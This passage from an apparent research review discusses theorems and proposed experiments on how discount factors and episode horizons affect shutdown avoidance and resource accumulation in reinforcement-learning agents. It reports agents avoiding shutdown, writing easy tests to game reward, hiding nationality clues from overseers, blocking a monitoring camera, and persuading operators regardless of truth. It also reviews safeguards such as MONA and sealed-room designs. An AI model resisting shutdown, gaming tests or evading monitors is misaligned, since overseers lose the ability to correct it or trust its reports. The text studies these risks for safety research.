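3. Swap the two rewards. Visiting R now gives the larger reward more than once, while shutdown gives the smaller one once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

If n recurrent states satisfy V > 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that do not, and at least n/(n+1) of the goals avoid shutdown. The discount factor enters only through V. Suppose the new states form a long row, one step apart, and the agent can stay in any of them. A state k steps away has V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ), which gives:

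| γ | Furthest state with V > 1 | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step away | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4 steps away | 80% |
| 0.9 | 22 steps away | 96% |
| 0.99 | 459 steps away | 99.8% |

If the row had only ten states, the minimum would be 91% at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. The assumption about negative rewards matters too. If shutdown gives −1, R gives −2 and V is 10, shutdown is optimal both before and after the swap.

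The γ in this proof is the discount factor that the agent applies in the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar use a single γ throughout, so they assume without showing that the training horizon carries over. The same argument works with a deadline in place of discounting. An agent that expected everything to end in five steps could visit only the four nearest states more than once, and the minimum share would be 80%. The theorem's prediction after training therefore depends on which of the deadlines in the machine example the agent has learned.

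### Thorstad's objection

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He imagines a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person has never had to decide whether to steal one, but if they have learned not to steal garden snakes, they will probably not steal this one either. If every goal compatible with their past experience were equally likely, the chance of their leaving it alone would be at most one half, and it would fall as we listed more things they could do with the snake.

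Thorstad argues that current AI systems generalize from features such as theft and danger in much the same way. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests is likely to honour one in a new setting, particularly if the request is urgent and well justified. He accepts that training with too few shutdown requests could be dangerous, but notes that the theorem provides no evidence of this.

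Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes it, so they could accept much of this objection. It seems to rule out reading 96% as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about the horizon. Ngo and colleagues start from the same premise, that models learn features that generalize, but conclude that goals will extend to longer time frames. If an agent has learned that investing is worthwhile whenever enough time remains, sensible generalization to a longer run would mean investing more.

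### A sealed room that opens when the episode ends

Some researchers have proposed short horizons as a safeguard. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that maximizes reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also gives the reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's words can affect the outside world only after it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, and gaining money or influence there would not increase that reward.

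This agent plans explicitly for the episode, so its designers do not have to rely on training to produce the right goal. But the agent might still suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains, which someone could change after the door opens. Past experience fits this theory as well as the correct one, and an agent that believed it would have a reason to influence what the operator does later.

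Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing theories that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that sufficiently accurate theories of the dangerous kind always need more memory than the correct theory of the world, that the room does not leak, and that the agent starts with some belief in the correct theory. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1 as the penalty increases. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

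These theorems are about an algorithm that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. They also hold only in the long run, so they don't cover the early episodes. Even a working version could not test its ideas outside the room during an episode, and it would have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

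### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that designers can use with current systems. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step, as if γ were 0, but this reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent would learn to buy the machine if the overseer could see that it pays for itself, but would have no incentive to learn to make an investment whose purpose the overseer does not understand.

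MONA was tested in three environments. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote very easy tests and earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, measured reward was lower but the code was better. In another environment, a model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide clues about nationality in the wording, but MONA did not.

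In the remaining environment, an agent on a grid earns reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole if it first uses one to block the camera. Blocking earns no reward in itself, so only an agent that looks ahead has a reason to do it. Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies for a range of planning horizons and found that blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. When they added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

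The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based the approval on the results, the hidden clues returned. With this method, the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer would not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for present systems, whose risks they consider limited.

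Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Carlsmith points out that a model rewarded immediately for actions that look good for a company's long-term profit may come to pursue long-term profit. MONA's far-sighted approval is this kind of reward. Designers could also undo the safeguard by training several MONA agents and keeping the one with the highest measured return, because the agents that cheated in the programming task had higher returns.

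### Indifference to how long the run lasts

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In their grid worlds, an agent collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The training reward encouraged it to press the button about half the time and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time it had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

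Thorstad objects to how much an indifferent agent gives up. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields nine. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect nine coins, while the indifferent agent would average five, and the gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The method also targets only attempts to prolong the run. An agent that already has a long run ahead of it still has just as much reason to accumulate resources during that time.

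## Horizon sweeps that would test the prediction

A *horizon sweep* trains otherwise identical agents at several discount factors or episode lengths. The five proposals below mostly use environments small enough to solve exactly, so an experimenter can calculate the expected result before training the agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends starting with small environments where the experimenter is already confident of the outcome, and stating the hypothesis in advance. Stating it in advance matters here because a rising, falling or flat curve would be easy to explain after seeing it.

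### Random rewards on the fork

At the fork, the agent chooses between one permanent state and a longer branch that passes through d intermediate states before offering three permanent ones. The experimenter would draw many reward functions, with each state's reward uniform between 0 and 1. For each reward function, they would train a separate agent at every combination of γ (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999) and d (1, 10 and 100). They would record the share of agents that choose the longer branch.

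For optimal agents with d = 10, the formula for the fork gives shares of 0.587, 0.726 and 0.748 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. With d = 100, the shares are 0.592 at γ = 0.99 and 0.726 at γ = 0.999. The rise should therefore come at a higher γ when the delay is longer. The sweep should vary d along with γ because this prediction is more demanding than a share that rises with γ. With d = 1, the share should hardly change, since it is already 0.725 at γ = 0.9.

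The number of reward functions needed depends on how far apart two predicted shares, p and q, are. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each setting needs about

7.85 × (p(1−p) + q(1−q)) / (p−q)²

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do this sort of calculation for reinforcement learning. They warn that the true error rates can differ from the stated ones when the data do not fit the test's assumptions. For the fork, the formula gives:

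| Comparison | Delay d | Predicted shares | Separate reward functions, per setting | Shared reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 and 0.99 | 10 | 0.587 and 0.726 | about 180 | about 63 |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.999 | 10 | 0.726 and 0.748 | about 6,600 | about 420 |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.999 | 100 | 0.592 and 0.726 | about 190 | about 63 |

The last column applies if the experimenter reuses the same reward functions at both discount factors. With d = 10, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the best branch for only about 2.5% of reward functions, with around 2.3% switching to the longer branch and 0.2% switching away from it. Chance differences between samples can easily hide such a small effect if the two groups of agents get different reward functions. Reusing the same ones lets the experimenter ignore those on which both agents make the same choice and count only the switches.

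*From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of luck in poker in the same way. Its language-model agents played each deal twice, swapping seats in between, and every method was tested on the same set of deals.

Sharing reward functions helps less if agents make mistakes. Suppose each agent chooses the wrong branch 5% of the time, independently of the others. Most switches between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 would then result from errors, and the experiment would need about 2,400 shared reward functions instead of 420.

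If the share of agents choosing the longer branch at d = 10 did not rise between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that would count against the prediction, provided that agents trained in the same way usually chose correctly at d = 1. A rise of the same size at every delay would also count against it, because discounting should have almost no effect at d = 1.

A sudden collapse at one particular delay would suggest a limit inside the algorithm. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) reports such a limit in a test of how long agents could remember one piece of information. One agent did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, and its training procedure passed learning signals back through exactly 30 steps.

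Patterson and colleagues advise caution with random problems because they tend not to resemble the problems people care about. Random rewards suit this test because Turner and colleagues make claims about most reward functions, but the result would not show how agents behave when people write the rewards.

The fork would test resource accumulation if the agent gained one coin in each intermediate state and had to spend d coins to enter any of the three later permanent states. If every coin count is a separate state with its own random reward, coins have no value in themselves on average, and the predicted shares stay the same. The experimenter could then report how many coins agents collected as well as which branch they chose. Gladstone AI's POWERplay could calculate the POWER of each state, but the agents' choices are the more direct measurement.

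### Saving at different discount factors

The growth model from economics gives an exact prediction, that the agent should save a share αγ of its output. With α = 0.4, the optimal shares at γ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.396. To test this, an experimenter would train agents at each γ, turn off their random exploration, and plot the average share saved against γ. The points should lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.4.

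If the saved share varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, distinguishing γ = 0.9 from γ = 0.99 would take about 30 agents at each value, while a handful at each would be enough to distinguish γ = 0.5 from γ = 0.9. The experimenter would have to check that standard deviation in a pilot. A slope close to zero would count against the prediction, provided the agents were adequately tuned and trained for long enough.

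Shi measures how well each agent has learned by averaging, over a grid of possible states, the squared difference between the capital the agent would carry forward and the optimal amount. The paper's text describes capital as not wearing out, but in its equations capital is used up at every step. Anyone reusing the model should follow the equations, because an experimenter who programmed the description would be comparing agents with the wrong optimum.

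A version with durable capital would make the test stricter. With α still at 0.4, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 should increase the long-run stock by only 17% if all capital wears out at every step, but almost twelvefold if only 2% of it does. If the same change in γ increased trained agents' stocks by similar proportions in both versions, the agents would not be responding to γ as the theory predicts.

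*Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers another task with a known answer. A household expects its wages to fall and has to save beforehand. Savings earn no interest, so the household should multiply its spending by γ at each step, a fall of 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. The experimenter can therefore estimate the discount factor an agent is acting on from its spending alone. The paper also reports that the speed and accuracy of learning are sensitive to errors in the value estimate, so agents might miss the right answer even in this simple task.

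Two additions would help separate changes in what agents are trying to do from changes in how well they learn. The first would reward agents only for their final balance at a fixed last step. The best policy is then the same at every γ above 0, so any difference in saving must come from learning. The second builds on Kaplowitz's approach of starting agents near the optimal solution. Half of the agents could start near the optimum for γ = 0.5 and half near the optimum for γ = 0.99, and all would then train at γ = 0.9. If γ determines how much they save, both groups should move towards a share of 0.36.

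### Deadlines and clocks

To test the effect of episode length, suppose an agent's coins earn 5% per step, its reward is the logarithm of what it spends, and γ is 0.99. Because the reward is logarithmic, the agent should divide its wealth between the remaining steps in proportion to their weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. With n steps left, including the present one, it should spend a fraction (1−γ)/(1−γⁿ) of its coins. If the episode never ends, it should spend 1% per step.

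The experimenter trains agents with T = 20, 50 and 100. At each length, the algorithm treats the limit either as a termination or as a truncation with bootstrapping, and the agent either can or cannot see the clock. The measurement is the agent's holdings at each step, as a multiple of what it started with. The predictions for three of the combinations are:

| T | Termination, visible clock: highest holdings | Termination, visible clock: at last step | Termination, hidden clock: at last step | Bootstrapping: at last step |
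|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (at the start) | 0.11 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.5 (step 27) | 0.17 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 6.4 (step 77) | 0.73 | 17 | 46 |

An agent that can see a real deadline should save until about 23 steps remain and then run down its holdings, so it should never accumulate in a 20-step episode. An agent that bootstraps should keep saving until the last step, regardless of episode length. An agent that cannot see the clock should save more slowly, because termination acts like extra discounting, but it should not run down its holdings at the end.

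The predicted differences at T = 100 are large enough that the experiment would need few runs. If agents with a visible clock and a real deadline still held most of their savings at the last step, that would be evidence against the prediction that a fixed end stops accumulation. If agents that bootstrapped ran their savings down, the experimenter should check the code for bugs before doubting the theory.

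Even with the clock hidden, an agent may still estimate the time from its holdings, which are the kind of clue that Pardo and colleagues describe. Varying the starting amount widely would weaken this clue. The network should also have no memory, since an agent that remembers earlier steps could count them. The hidden-clock predictions are approximate because they assume that the agent cannot work out the time at all.

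Bootstrapping with a visible clock is most likely to go wrong. The agent should ignore the clock, but the target for the last step uses the estimated value of the next clock reading. The agent never acts at that reading, so the algorithm never corrects the estimate. Some episodes should also start with large holdings, or the agent may never learn what they are worth.

Episode length can affect learning even when the targets are correct. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with time limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave better average results and less variation because they returned a stuck car to the start sooner. The cleanest comparison therefore keeps T fixed, so that resets are equally frequent, and varies only whether the time limit is treated as termination or bootstrapped through.

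Experimenters should also check the targets in the code. When Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison of two algorithms on a simulated robot, they found a possible bug in how one software package handled time limits. They suggest it may have disadvantaged one of the algorithms in the original study. Towers and colleagues note that Gymnasium applies a truncating time limit by default, so an experimenter who wants a real deadline has to program it.

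### Running agents for ten times as long

The same savings task can show whether a learned deadline still affects an agent in a longer run. Agents see the step number and the announced length of each run. One group trains only on 100-step episodes. Another trains on episodes of 20 to 100 steps, so that it can learn what the announced length means. The experimenter then tests both groups in 1,000-step runs without further training.

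Step 95 is the most informative point to measure, because every agent has reached it in 100-step runs. In those runs, the agent has five steps left and should spend about 20% of its coins. In a 1,000-step run, it has 905 steps left and should spend about 1%. An agent that has learned to spend according to the step number will still spend about 20% in the longer run.

Agents from the fixed-length group will probably keep spending near 20%, while agents from the mixed group will probably move most of the way towards 1%. If the fixed-length agents also cut their spending to about 1%, that would count against the idea that agents keep acting on a training deadline after training ends. If the mixed group stayed at 20%, that would suggest that even training on varied lengths does not teach agents to plan for lengths they have not seen.

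An agent from the fixed-length group trained with only one announced episode length, so its network may respond arbitrarily to a new one. Tests at 200, 500 and 1,000 steps would show whether its spending changes systematically with the announced length. Another group that bootstrapped at step 100 should spend 1% throughout both training and the longer test.

### Turn limits for language models

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for running a horizon sweep on language models. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning while varying the number of turns allowed in testing. The trained models' advantage was large when they had plenty of turns, but it shrank under tight limits and sometimes reversed. They also calculated the best possible success rate at each limit and found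 that tight limits had not simply made the tasks impossible.

In FrozenLake, one of the tasks Zhu and colleagues used, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The task is small enough that they could calculate the exact value of every action for the number of turns remaining. They sampled 16 actions from each model in the same situations. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations, but in 65.7% of those that followed a deliberately inserted mistake. Extra turns seem to have helped it mainly by giving it time to recover from mistakes, so a higher success rate at a longer turn limit does not show that an agent is making better investments.

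The number of turns an agent takes is no better as a measure of investment, because a longer episode could contain useful preparation or wasted steps. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), average episode length in the household tasks of ALFWorld rose from 12.4 to 43.9 steps as γ increased from 0.5 to 1. The paper warns that agents with a very high γ may explore too much and gather redundant information.

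A better test would use an investment the experimenter can identify, such as spending 20 turns building a tool that makes success at a 10-turn task more likely. This is worthwhile only if the episode limit is at least 30 turns. The experimenter would train copies of one model with limits of 15, 25 and 50 turns, plus a group with a mixture of limits, and test all of them at each limit and at 250 turns. The instructions would state the limit but not mention the tool's value. The experimenter would then measure how often each agent builds the tool.

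The tool should raise the success rate by a large amount. If it raised the rate from 80% to 90%, an agent would need about 200 attempts with the tool and 200 without it to detect the improvement reliably. If it raised the rate from 40% to 90%, about ten of each would be enough.

Copies trained with a 50-turn limit should usually build the tool at that limit, and copies trained with a 15- or 25-turn limit should not build it at theirs. It would count against the prediction if the 50-turn group rarely built the tool despite having tried it often enough in training to see the benefit. The test at 250 turns would show whether agents that never benefited from the tool in training build it when given more time. The mixed group resembles Zhu and colleagues' BudgetMix RL, which varies the turn limit during training and gave better results across a range of limits.

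These agents should get equal amounts of experience as well as equal numbers of updates. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns with schedules that raised the limit gradually, and trained for 200 updates. Over the same number of updates, an agent limited to 50 turns can gather more than three times as many turns of experience as one limited to 15. If the experimenter raises the limit in stages, as Xi and colleagues did to prevent training from collapsing, every group should have a comparable schedule.

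The experimenter should also check how far back the algorithm assigns credit. Cai and colleagues trained agents over sequences of three games but credited each update to the agent's notes only with the result of the next game, because the cards in later games added too much noise. An agent trained this way has a horizon of one game for most purposes, however long the sequence is.

Finally, a single measurement at the end of training could mislead. Alparslan and colleagues found that the rate of instrumental behaviour rose and then fell during training, so the experimenter should test saved copies of the agent from several stages.

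### Controls

Every small environment in these proposals has an exact optimum, and the experimenter should calculate it for each setting. An agent's distance from the optimum for its own γ measures its competence. Osband and colleagues use a convenient scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. But at a low γ, late mistakes barely reduce the return, so an agent could score almost 1 while handling its savings badly near the end of the episode. The experimenter should therefore also compare the agent's actions directly with the optimal ones, as Shi does.

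Comparing each agent with the optimal policies for the other discount factors also helps. If an agent trained at γ = 0.99 saves exactly as much as is optimal at γ = 0.95, something in the algorithm, such as a hidden deadline, may have shortened its horizon. Generally poor learning is probably not the cause.

All agents in a comparison should receive the same number of environment steps and updates. Patterson and colleagues prefer a fixed number of steps to a fixed number of episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. But equal training can still disadvantage agents with a high γ, whose value estimates take longer to settle. The experimenter should keep training until the distance from the optimum stops shrinking, and report results at several points during training.

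Rewards need rescaling because a reward of 1 per step has a total value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Multiplying all rewards by 1−γ puts steady rewards on the same scale and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also makes one-off rewards very small at a high γ, so agents may fail to learn from them. The experimenter should run some agents without the rescaling, and could test, as Osband and colleagues did, whether multiplying rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100 changes the results.

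*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) shows why these precautions matter. Its agents learned to adjust another algorithm's settings while that algorithm ran. A larger γ made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. The most effective approach combined γ = 0.99 with shifted rewards.

The best learning rate and other settings may differ between discount factors, so the experimenter should tune them separately at each γ. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of combinations of settings for every algorithm being compared, then rerunning the chosen combination with new random seeds. Without new seeds, the reported result partly reflects luck during tuning.

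In a horizon sweep, γ defines the agent's objective, so each group's settings should be tuned on the return discounted at that group's γ. Patterson and colleagues advise judging agents by undiscounted return if γ is only an aid to learning, but tuning on that score in a horizon sweep would favour far-sighted agents in every group and could hide the effect of γ.

Random seeds determine a network's initial weights and the chance events in its environment. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the two. If one seed controls both, a change to the network can alter the environment's starting state, so the agents being compared no longer face the same conditions.

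They also consider five runs too few for a strong claim in almost all cases. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs went very badly, and ten runs would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Thirty runs gave an accurate average. The experimenter should keep failed runs in the results, since an agent that never learned to save is also evidence about how training works.

*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking, found that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment. It recommends testing how an algorithm behaves instead of ranking algorithms. A horizon sweep is one such experiment, and it can need fewer runs if the experimenter chooses settings with clearly different predictions. Testing one trend chosen in advance is also better than comparing every pair of settings, because each extra comparison adds another chance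 of a false positive.

### Telling the explanations apart

A higher γ or a longer T can change accumulation by changing the agent's objective, by helping or hindering learning, or through the way the algorithm handles the end of an episode. In longer tests, the result also depends on how the agent generalizes. More than one of these factors can affect the same experiment, so each pattern below comes with a further check.

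| Result | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation follows the predicted curve, and agents are close to the optimum for their own γ | Changed objective | Reward only the final balance at a fixed end; the differences between discount factors should disappear |
| Accumulation rises with γ, but agents with a low γ save less than is optimal for them | Failed learning at low γ | Start these agents near their optimum and see whether they stay there |
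| Accumulation rises and then falls, and agents with a high γ are far from their optimum | Failed learning at high γ | Train for longer and rescale the rewards |
| Raising γ has little effect, and agents match the optimum for a shorter horizon | Boundary handling, or a short credit window in the algorithm | Bootstrap at the limit, then separately lengthen the credit window |
| Agents run down their savings before T even though the algorithm should bootstrap | Boundary handling | Inspect the last target in each episode and start some episodes with large holdings |
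| Agents are close to the optimum at the training length but keep the old deadline in longer runs | Generalization of a habit | Train on mixed lengths |
| Agents are close to the optimum at the training length and save for longer in longer runs | Generalization of a goal that extends past the old deadline | Announce several different lengths and see whether saving changes with each |
| Accumulation stays flat although the optimum rises, and none of the checks above changes this | The prediction fails for these trained agents | Repeat with a different learning algorithm |
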